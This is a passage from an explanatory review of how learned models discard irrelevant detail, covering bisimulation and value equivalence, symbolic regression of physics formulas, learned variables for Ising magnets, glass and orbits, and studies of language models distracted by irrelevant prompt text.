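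Planning improved where the hierarchy did drop detail. In the maze, a model with one level reached the goal in 18% of trials and a model with three levels in 73%. Part of the gain came from breaking a long route into shorter stages. Dropping detail can also help because the goal is an image of the robot at a particular place, and a planner that compares every detail will try to match the position of the robot's legs too. To isolate this effect, the researchers had a two-level model plan entirely at its lower level but measure its distance from the goal in the upper level's representation. It succeeded in 31% of trials.

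### What an agent can ignore

A program that acts to earn rewards, such as points in a game, can also ignore any difference between two states that never affects its rewards. Under a definition called *bisimulation*, two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to equivalent states. The second condition extends the comparison to all later rewards.

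Because few states are exactly equivalent, researchers use a distance instead. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, give its general form for an agent that follows a fixed policy:

d(x1, x2) = c_R · (difference in reward) + c_T · D(next states after x1, next states after x2)

Here c_R and c_T are constants, and D measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are, using d itself as the distance between individual states. If c_R is 1 and c_T is 0.9, two states that give the same reward now are 0.9 apart when one will give 1 more on the next step and nothing else differs. Two images of a robot in the same posture, with different videos playing behind it, have equal rewards, and the next images again differ only in the background. The largest distance between any two such images is therefore at most 0.9 times itself, so it must be zero.

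An encoder whose distances match d gives both images the same representation, provided that the background changes independently of the agent's actions and does not affect the reward. Luo and colleagues prove this for the original form of the distance, but some of the less computationally demanding versions that researchers use in practice do not have this property in general.

*Value equivalence* allows a model to discard still more. Christopher Grimm and others introduced the term in 2020 for a model that may describe the world wrongly as long as it gives the right values, where the value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. For a chosen set of policies and value functions, the model must agree with the real environment on

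(expected reward now) + γ · (expected value of the next state)

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a door leads at random to one of two rooms, worth 10 and 0. A model in which the door always leads to a single imaginary room worth 5 gives the door the right value, although no such room exists. Bisimulation would keep the two rooms apart, because they differ in reward.

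DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves. Training doesn't require the model to reconstruct the board or the screen, so the model can leave out scenery that has no effect on play.

### Tests with distracting backgrounds

Researchers test whether an agent can ignore its surroundings by placing images, videos or random noise behind a simulated robot. According to Luo and colleagues, most earlier studies of bisimulation methods used grey-scale videos and tested the agents only on backgrounds they had not seen in training. Such a test does not separate the ability to ignore a distractor from the ability to cope with a new one. Scores for the same method also varied between studies.

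Luo and colleagues compared five methods that learn a distance of this kind with two simpler ones, in 370 combinations of task and noise. One of the simpler methods, SAC, trains its encoder only through the rewards. The other, DeepMDP, adds a training loss for predicting the reward and another for predicting the next representation. The researchers measured the rewards the agents earned and how well each encoder filtered out the distractors.

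A distance-learning method came first both when the agent saw images and when it received a list of measurements, but the two simple methods did surprisingly well. Grey-scale videos made the tasks only a little harder, so earlier successes against them are weak evidence that a method can filter out distractors. Independent noise in every pixel was much more difficult. The winner on lists of measurements succeeded mostly because it predicted its next representation and rescaled its representations to a standard length. When the researchers isolated the effect of the distance loss, they found that it did little to filter out distractors.

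This result counts more against learning the distance explicitly than against using bisimulation to define relevance. Bisimulation treats states as equivalent if they have equal rewards and lead to equivalent states. DeepMDP's two losses match these conditions by training the encoder to support predictions of the reward and the next latent state. An encoder that supports both predictions has to keep what bisimulation keeps, so the distance loss adds little.

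### When the task changes

The mass of a pendulum's bob affects the tension in the string but not the period. A model built only to predict periods could discard the mass, but it could not then predict whether the string will break. Similarly, a representation trained for one purpose can lack information needed for another. Training an encoder to ignore changes of colour helps it to recognise objects under different lights, but would be a mistake if the encoder later has to judge whether fruit is ripe.

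Bisimulation and value equivalence are especially likely to discard details that matter later, because they define relevance by a single reward. If the rewards behind the door change so that the rooms are worth 0 and 4, the door is worth 2, but a model with one imaginary room can't be used to work this out because it has no record of the two rooms. If the agent has not yet found any reward, every state it has seen gives the same reward, so the distance between any two of them is zero and the representation collapses.

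Training a model to recover its own actions avoids the dependence on reward, but it too can discard something useful. In a further experiment by Sobal and colleagues, the videos contained several dots, including one that stood still and one that moved with the actions. Zhang and colleagues cite the errors in locating these two dots, where guessing gives 0.235:

| Training | Stationary dot | Dot moved by the actions |
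|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.066 | 0.277 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.272 | 0.035 |

Each method lost the dot that the other kept. The stationary dot could be a distractor or an obstacle that the agent will have to avoid later, and nobody can tell which from the videos. Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of training for DROID. Their hierarchy also keeps fine detail at its lowest level, while a planner works with the coarser summaries above. Such a model can serve more tasks than one built around a single reward, but for any one task it has to store and predict more irrelevant detail.

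## Do learned models find the variables physics uses?

Physicists agree on which variables govern a planet's orbit, or a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Researchers can therefore check whether a learned model of such a system has kept those variables, as well as whether it predicts accurately.

### Programs that search for formulas

*Symbolic regression* is the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so trying them all could take longer than the age of the universe. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) describes a program that first reduces the number of variables. It starts by applying dimensional analysis to the variables' units, the same method that removes mass from the formula for a pendulum's period. It then fits a neural network to the table and uses it to test for symmetry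 and separability.

The program tests for symmetry by adding the same amount to two inputs and checking whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the output depends on those inputs only through their difference, so the program replaces them with that difference. In the terms of earlier sections, the difference screens off the original inputs. The program needs the network for this test because a table rarely contains two rows that differ only by such a shift. It runs similar tests for sums, products and ratios.

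A formula is separable if it is a product or a sum of parts that share no variables. To test for a product of two parts, the program picks a typical value for each input, c1 and c2, and checks whether

f(x1, x2) = f(x1, c2) · f(c1, x2) / f(c1, c2)

With c1 = 2 and c2 = 3, both sides equal 80 for the formula x1 · x2² at x1 = 5 and x2 = 4. For x1 + x2 at the same values, the left side is 9 and the right side is 9.6, so the formula fails the test. When a formula passes, the program solves each part as a smaller problem.

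For Newton's law of gravitation, the table gives the force for random values of nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses and three coordinates for each body. Checking the units reduces the nine inputs to six ratios, and two symmetries reduce these to four variables. The program then finds that the remaining expression is a function of the mass ratio times a function of the other three variables, and identifies both by fitting polynomials.

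The program recovered all 100 formulas in a test set taken from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while Eureqa, an earlier commercial program, recovered 71. On a harder set, the program recovered 90% of the formulas and Eureqa recovered 15%.

The designers supplied the units, although the program could solve more than 90 of the 100 formulas without them. They also gave it tables that listed only the variables in each formula, so the test does not show how well the program rejects irrelevant inputs. The data were almost free of noise. To recover the law of gravitation, the program needed a million examples and could tolerate noise of only about one part in 100,000.

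Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, report a version that typically tolerates far more noise and uses the slopes of the fitted network to find more general kinds of structure. For example, the kinetic energy of a body moving in a plane is ½m(vx² + vy²). Its slopes with respect to vx and vy are m·vx and m·vy, and their ratio does not depend on m. A ratio that stays the same as m changes indicates that the two velocities affect the energy only through a single combined quantity, the speed. But *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates that describe the system.

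### Learned combinations and variables counted from video

Units often leave several combinations of variables to choose from. Consider a fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. The heat it carries may depend on the gap h, the temperature difference ΔT, gravity g, and the fluid's thermal expansion α, viscosity ν and heat diffusivity κ. These six quantities involve three units (metres, seconds and kelvins), which leaves three independent combinations without units:

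α·ΔT, g·h³/ν² and ν/κ

In 2022 Xiaoyu Xie and others introduced *dimensionless learning*, which raises such combinations to adjustable powers, multiplies them together, and searches for the powers at which the result best predicts the target. If every power is 1, the product is

g · α · ΔT · h³ / (ν · κ)

This is the Rayleigh number, which physicists use to describe this kind of flow. The method recovered it from published measurements. In the same year, Joseph Bakarji and others built a similar search into the first layer of a neural network. Both methods can drop a quantity by giving it a power of zero, but neither can add one that the researchers left off the list.

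Boyuan Chen and others, also in 2022, tried to determine how many variables are needed to describe a system's state from video alone, without a list of quantities to start from. They trained a network to compress the current frames into a representation and predict the next frames from it, then estimated the number of dimensions that the representations occupied. One way to do this is to count neighbours. If the states vary in two dimensions, doubling the radius around a state multiplies the number of other states within it by about 4, and in four dimensions by about 16. The researchers then trained a second network to describe each state with only the estimated number of variables.

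The estimated number of variables was about 2 for a single pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed. For a double pendulum it was 4.7, compared with the four variables physicists use (two angles and two speeds). Two of the four learned variables corresponded loosely to the angles, but the researchers could not identify the other two. A network won't necessarily learn the physicists' variables, because any reversible mixture of angle and speed describes the state equally well. The method also counts everything that varies in the video, so a second pendulum swinging in the background would add two variables even if it had no effect on the first.

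### Differences that shrink as the scale grows

For some systems, physicists have a theory that identifies which details stop mattering at large scales. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, in which neighbouring spins tend to have the same value. Below a critical temperature most spins line up, and above it heat destroys this order. To study the large-scale behaviour, physicists replace each block of four spins with a single spin that takes the majority value, shrink the grid to match, and repeat. This is called *coarse-graining*, and the *renormalization group* describes how a system changes under repeated coarse-graining.

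Suppose that two magnets near the critical point differ slightly in one respect. If each step rescales lengths by a factor b, it multiplies the difference by

b^y

where y depends on the kind of difference. If y is positive, the difference grows and physicists call it a *relevant direction*. If y is negative, the difference shrinks and the direction is *irrelevant*. With b = 2, ten steps multiply a difference by 1,024 if y is 1 and divide it by 1,024 if y is −1.

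In the two-dimensional Ising model, the distance from the critical temperature is a relevant direction with y = 1. The shape of the grid is an irrelevant one. Magnets that differ only in irrelevant directions share the same *critical exponents*. One of these, ν (unrelated to the viscosity above), describes how the distance ξ over which spins tend to agree grows near the critical temperature Tc:

ξ ∝ |T − Tc|^(−ν)

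The exact value of ν in two dimensions is 1, so halving the distance from the critical temperature doubles ξ. Whether a variable is irrelevant again depends on what is being predicted. Replacing a square grid with a triangular one leaves ν unchanged but raises the critical temperature from 2.27 to 3.64, in units of the interaction strength.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, trained a network to find a coarse-graining rule for itself. The network summarises a small block of spins as a variable H. Its objective is to maximise

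I(H; E)

where E is the environment, meaning the spins beyond a buffer zone around the block. The buffer prevents the network from scoring well by recording details that are correlated only with nearby spins.

When the network had one output for a block of four spins, it weighted all four equally, which amounts to majority rule. The researchers applied the learned rule up to four times to grids of 128 by 128 spins. They located the critical temperature to within 1% and estimated ν as 1.0 ± 0.15. That margin is wide, but it excludes 0.63, the value for three-dimensional Ising magnets.

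They also added noise to a different model, in which each tile covers two neighbouring sites on a grid. The noise was pairs of spins strongly linked to each other but to nothing else. These pairs formed a conspicuous pattern, but the network gave them weights close to zero because they carried no information about distant parts of the grid. Networks of the same type trained in the usual way, to match the overall distribution of the data, learned different features and generally did not perform this kind of coarse-graining.

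Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave the network only samples of spin configurations, with no formula for the energy, no coarse-graining rule and no critical exponents. But they decided what counted as relevant by choosing the objective, which was to keep the information a block of spins carries about distant spins.

### When does a learned variable count as physical?

Glass is harder because physicists have no agreed theory of why a cooling liquid becomes rigid. In 2015 Cubuk and others trained a classifier to recognise which particles in such a liquid were about to move out of place, using measurements F of the distances and angles to neighbouring particles. They called its output *softness*:

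S = w · F − b

where w is a list of learned weights and b a learned threshold. In later simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of moving had positive softness. The energy barrier that a particle appeared to need to overcome also changed roughly in proportion to its softness. Anyone can calculate softness from the formula, but nobody has identified it with a known physical property such as density or stress.

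*Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a test for whether such a quantity is part of a system's physics or only correlates with something that is. A learned variable is an *effective variable* if its relation to the behaviour it is supposed to govern holds under every variation that the relevant theory treats as irrelevant. It is a *proxy* if at least one of those variations breaks the relation. A variable is *certified* when scientists have good grounds to believe that the relation holds across the whole range of variations, and have specified that range independently of the successes used to test it. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by reclassifying the variation that caused it as relevant.

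By this standard, Freeborn considers the learned Ising variable certified. The renormalization group specifies which differences between magnets should not matter. In 2021, Gordon and others showed theoretically why an objective like Koch-Janusz and Ringel's selects the features that dominate over long distances. The estimated exponent also agrees with the exact value, and a later study of the tile model obtained 1.00037 for another quantity whose theoretical value is 1. These arguments don't depend on recognising the learned rule as majority rule, so the same reasoning could certify a variable that nobody can yet interpret.

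Softness is not certified, because no accepted theory specifies which changes in material, density or preparation should leave its relation to movement intact. Some theories of glass give local structure no central role. There is also a problem with the method of inference, which Swain, Ridout and Nemenman tested in 2024 on an artificial system whose energy barriers they knew. With realistic amounts of data, the method predicted movements accurately but consistently underestimated the barriers. Freeborn does not conclude that softness is a proxy, since it may be an effective variable that nobody can yet certify.

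The Ising variable passes largely because physicists had already worked out the theory of such magnets, so learned variables are easiest to certify where they are least needed. Freeborn also describes a way to certify variables in less well-understood systems. For example, a theory of glass might predict that changing the density alters how many particles are soft but not how softness relates to movement. If researchers predicted this before running the experiment and the prediction held, the result would support the claim that density is irrelevant to the relation. Several such successes, across different materials and kinds of change, could eventually certify softness.

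### A transformer trained on orbits

The systems described so far were designed to find a small number of variables. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a general-purpose model finds them when trained only to predict. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. To turn positions into symbols, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each spanning about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

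The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately (R² above 0.9999). To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers examined how it generalised from a little extra training. In Newton's mechanics, the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies determine everything else about their motion. The researchers made up 100 quantities that depended only on these variables, trained the transformer briefly on each, and compared its predictions for different orbits. If it had organised its knowledge around Newton's variables, it should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But it often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

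They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then used symbolic regression to find a formula that described its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems they obtained five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m1))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)

where m1 is one of the two masses and r is the distance between the bodies. Newton's law is F ∝ m1·m2/r². None of the five formulas contained both masses, and three left out the distance. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses gave Newton's law every time. The strange formulas should not be read as laws that the transformer had stored, because symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no simple one fits well. But they do show that its force predictions followed no single simple law.

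Tests on the board game Othello suggest that such models instead keep the information their original training rewards. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in records of games, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had discarded distinctions between boards that did not affect which moves could come next.

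### Recovering Newton's law with help

Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had recovered the law of gravitation from 30 years of positions of 31 real bodies in the solar system (*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, 2022). Their network computed the force between each pair of bodies from their separation and one adjustable number for each body. It applied this force to one body and the opposite force to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then divided the total force on each body by that body's number to get its acceleration, as the second law requires. The adjustable numbers therefore played the role of masses.

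The researchers also rotated the data at random during training, so that no direction in space was special. After training, they used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched the network's forces. Of more than 100 million candidates, Newton's formula best balanced accuracy and simplicity. It predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. When the researchers used the formula to re-estimate the masses, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

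The network's designers had already decided that the force between two bodies depends only on their separation and one property of each, so the network could not have used most irrelevant variables even if they had improved its fit. The search still found how the force depends on these quantities, and that the property acting as mass in the second law also determines the strength of gravity.

The mass estimates were poor for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration because the gravitational pull on it is proportional to its mass. Its mass is therefore nearly as irrelevant to predicting its path as the mass of the bob is to predicting a pendulum's swing.

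This may account for part of the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. Their simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's mass would show up only as a slight movement of the Sun. Jupiter moves the Sun by about a third of the width of one of their bins. The transformer therefore had little information about a planet's mass and no need to infer it, although the force depends on it. The comparison model received the masses directly. But missing masses do not explain why the formulas left out distance, or why the transformer treated similar states differently.

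### Which assumptions change the result?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller changes that would lead a transformer to Newton's variables. They first examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. At the start of training, each of the 7,000 bins has a random internal code, so the codes of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its code had an R² of only 0.86. The codes preserved the rough layout of space but not the fine detail a model would need to calculate distances.

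Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This change let small errors accumulate when the models predicted many steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, and some predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the models much more stable. With both changes, they predicted orbits more accurately than models that used bins.

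The force still did not emerge as clearly as it might. What made the difference was the *context length*, the number of past positions that the model could use. The researchers tested how well a linear readout could recover the force, and how well it could recover the parameters of the elliptical orbit, such as its length and width. The R² values were:

| Context length | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
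|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model's internal variables resembled those of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. With two positions, they resembled Newton's. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt²

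A model that sees only two positions can do the first part by simple arithmetic, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The researchers removed the other 98 inputs themselves by limiting the context to two positions, because they knew those inputs are not needed to apply Newton's laws.

The change would not work unaltered on Vafa and colleagues' data. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the central body always had the same mass. If its mass varies between solar systems, two positions are not enough to determine the next one, because the same two positions could belong to a planet orbiting a light star or a heavy one. The readouts also show only that a simple calculation can recover the force from the model's internal state, not that the model would generalise correctly to new tasks involving force, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

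### Is it a defect to predict without them?

The model with the long context predicted orbits more accurately. If the positions are exact and the central mass is known, the earlier positions add no information beyond the last two. But when a model predicts from its own slightly wrong predictions, the earlier positions become useful again, just as other correlates of a variable become useful when that variable is measured badly. The ellipse is the better choice for someone who only wants to forecast undisturbed orbits. Its parameters are also legitimate physical variables that astronomers still use.

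A program can also predict new kinds of orbit without using force. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) describes a program that learned from the simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Ceres and Jupiter. It learned a function of successive positions that determines the next position, without learning Newton's laws of motion or gravitation. It then predicted the paths of objects launched from the Earth's orbit at higher speeds than the Earth's. Its designer had built in another assumption taken from physics, that a single function of this kind determines the motion.

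The case for Newton's variables is stronger when the task changes. After a spacecraft briefly fires its engine, a model based on force needs only the first two positions after the burn to predict its path, but a model that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will be wrong until most of them date from after the burn. Ellipses also fail when several bodies pull on one another strongly, while the formula that Lemos and colleagues recovered applies to any number of bodies. Liu and colleagues also speculate that models based on force will handle unfamiliar situations better.

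Vafa and colleagues offer some direct evidence from Othello. Networks whose generalisations depended more on the true state of the board also did better when retrained on new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces. The comparison covered only a few types of network, so it shows a correlation but doesn't establish that the better variables caused the better results. A network that keeps only what it needs to list the legal moves has to recover the rest of the board to work out which player has more pieces.

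## Do language models ignore irrelevant context?

A table of measurements has a fixed set of columns, but a language model's prompt can contain any text, including search results, an earlier conversation or a passing remark. To test whether a model ignores irrelevant text, researchers add text that doesn't change the right answer and check whether the model's answer changes.

In one well-known test problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

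In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and others published GSM-NoOp, a test that adds irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. The remarks reduced language models' accuracy by up to 65%. A year earlier, Freda Shi and others had found that a single irrelevant sentence could substantially reduce accuracy on similar problems.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues studied a later generation of models, including some that reason at length before they answer. The researchers took arithmetic problems and mixed in sentences about unrelated people, such as one saying that somebody enjoys sharing food. When irrelevant sentences surrounded a statement needed for the answer, models sometimes overlooked it.

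Minglai Yang and others made distractors easier to control in GSM-DC, a benchmark they presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025. Each problem is a network of quantities, some of which determine others, and the researchers add a chosen number of distractors, which are quantities that the answer does not depend on. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* that this work showed models became more sensitive to distractors as the number of distractors and the depth of reasoning increased.

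### When the average stays level

Judging by average accuracy, some newer models seem to have largely overcome the problem. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed meaningless letter strings totaling 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before questions from four tests. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test.

But an average can stay level while individual results change. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times, with and without the added text:

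| Number of questions | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| All 100 | 79% | 79% |

Average accuracy doesn't change, but accuracy on individual questions rises or falls by 6 points on average, which Zhang and colleagues call *instability*. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, it falls by 30 points, which they call *worst-tail degradation*.

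They measured both by asking each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. Chance alone makes two sets of 20 attempts differ. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, the difference will average about 10 points. The researchers therefore estimated how much instability chance would produce and subtracted it. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the results in percentage points were:

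| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in average | Instability | Fall in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. These figures may understate the effect because the researchers averaged over the ten texts before measuring the change for each question, so a text that helped could cancel out one that hurt.

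The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models, so testing one model does not show which questions will be affected in another. Results tended to change more on questions where a model's answers already varied, but this variation did not predict whether the model would do better or worse on them. Real web pages, earlier unrelated questions, and even ten tokens of nonsense also caused instability.

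The models in the table answered without reasoning first. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable with a little reasoning, but more reasoning did not remove the remaining failures. At high effort it rarely made new calculation errors, though it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these distractor studies, so the results don't show how the frontier models of late 2026 behave.

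### Distractors that resemble real prompts

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger average losses. They tested seven models on 11 datasets that covered reasoning, questions about retrieved documents, social bias and other aspects of behaviour, and the use of tools. Each prompt came with no distractor, a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that another language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The ordinary averages of the 11 scores for three of the models were:

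| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Similar passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Lee and colleagues report a fall of up to 80%, but they averaged scores with the harmonic mean, which one score near zero can pull down sharply. In the last row, one tool-use score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average fell by 45%, which is still a large loss.

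They also attribute a large drop on the social bias test to random distractors, but in their results it came from the similar passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with those passages, but only to 90.0 with random documents. This matters because similar passages may actively mislead a model, unlike random documents, which are merely irrelevant.

Giving the models tools such as a document search and a calculator improved their scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors. The researchers suggest that a model treats a distractor as evidence, uses it to choose its next search, and so collects more irrelevant material.

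### Less reasoning and fewer checks

Irrelevant text can also make a model stop reasoning too early. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before the problem.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 |
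| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 |

The models whose reasoning shrank by the largest proportion also lost the most accuracy. But on a set of science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens after answering an unrelated question, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. In a closer test of two models on the mathematics problems, most of the accuracy loss occurred on the medium and hard ones.

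The researchers also examined the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, on easier problems. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the reasoning before its first candidate answer was 12% shorter, but the reasoning after it, where the model would normally check its work, was 36% shorter. The reasoning mentioned the added text only rarely, and then as irrelevant.

To test whether the added text itself suppressed the checks, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly complete pieces of reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of cases without the text and 5% with it. Since the preceding reasoning was identical, the difference came from the rest of the prompt.

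Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect with distractors that resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, their models reasoned more and became less accurate. A model may reason more about a passage that looks relevant and still use it wrongly.

One model, gpt-oss-120b, answered the science questions of GPQA Diamond in all three studies:

| Study | Added text | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) |
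|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | random letter strings | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | random document | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | similar passage | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | random chat | 78.2 | 65.9 |
| Rodionov and colleagues | another question, already answered | 78.3 | 72.5 |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Shakespeare | 78.3 | 57.6 |

The studies differed in other ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Zhang and colleagues ran the model at its lowest reasoning effort, where it wrote less reasoning that could be lost. In the last row, the model wrote about a third as much reasoning as usual, and its accuracy fell below its low-effort accuracy in the first row.

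### Column names and typing errors

Some people paste rows of numbers into a prompt and ask a language model to predict the missing values. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested this use on artificial data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. They then changed details that had no bearing on the prediction, such as renaming "X0" to "First_Variable". With normally distributed inputs, the average error of GPT-4o-mini changed by these percentages:

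| Change | 10 examples in the prompt | 500 examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the columns | 26.1 | 29.5 | 2.2 |
| Order of the columns | 3.5 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| Order of the examples | 34.0 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Sentences replaced by a data format | 5.7 | 5.8 | 23.8 |

In the last column, the researchers had fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on the data. With inputs from a different distribution and ten examples, renaming the columns changed the error by 82%. Linear regression would give the same predictions whatever the names or order of the columns. Its average error was also lower, at 0.08, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini with 500 examples and 0.12 after fine-tuning.

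Liu and colleagues used a measure with the same weakness as average accuracy. A 0.1% change in average error does not show that individual predictions stayed the same, because some may have improved while others got worse. Even TabPFN, the model trained on artificial tables, was not completely immune to such changes.

Typing errors can also change a model's answers. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one letter in 10% of the words in each prompt, or inserted fillers such as "um". Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when the errors imitated hitting a neighbouring key, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. Its accuracy was 84.0% with fillers. Across four tests, neighbouring-key errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. The drop was larger with reasoning switched on, from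 90.5% to 75.8%.

Zhu and colleagues trace the failures to the way models divide text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelt one breaks into unusual fragments that draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. On the arithmetic problems, most failures involved errors in numbers. A reader can usually recover a misspelt "apples" from the rest of the problem but may not be able to recover a damaged number, so some of the loss may reflect missing information rather than distraction.

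Irrelevant details can change the medical advice that language models give. In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina and others rewrote patients' messages with typing errors, extra spaces, or a hesitant or dramatic tone, while keeping the clinical facts the same. The four models they tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to suggest that patients manage the problem themselves. That year, Krithik Vishwanath and others added unrelated remarks to medical exam questions, some of which used medical words in a non-medical sense, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%.

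### How irrelevant text affects an answer

Before producing the next word, a language model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of irrelevant text with the score for "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is".

| Sentence placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
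| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the other scores stay the same, a change of −2.3 divides the odds of "Berlin" by ten. The longer sentence about computers therefore lowered the odds of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did.

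The explanation involves *attention heads*, the components that carry information forward from earlier words. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among those words. Kukreja and colleagues identified heads that shift part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then raise the scores of words related to computers. They also carry less information from the question, so they add less to the score for "Berlin". The information about Germany remains in the model but has less effect on the answer.

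Blocking these heads from reading the irrelevant text reverses both effects. If a head gives a share a of its attention to that text, blocking it multiplies what the head reads from everything else by

1 / (1 − a)

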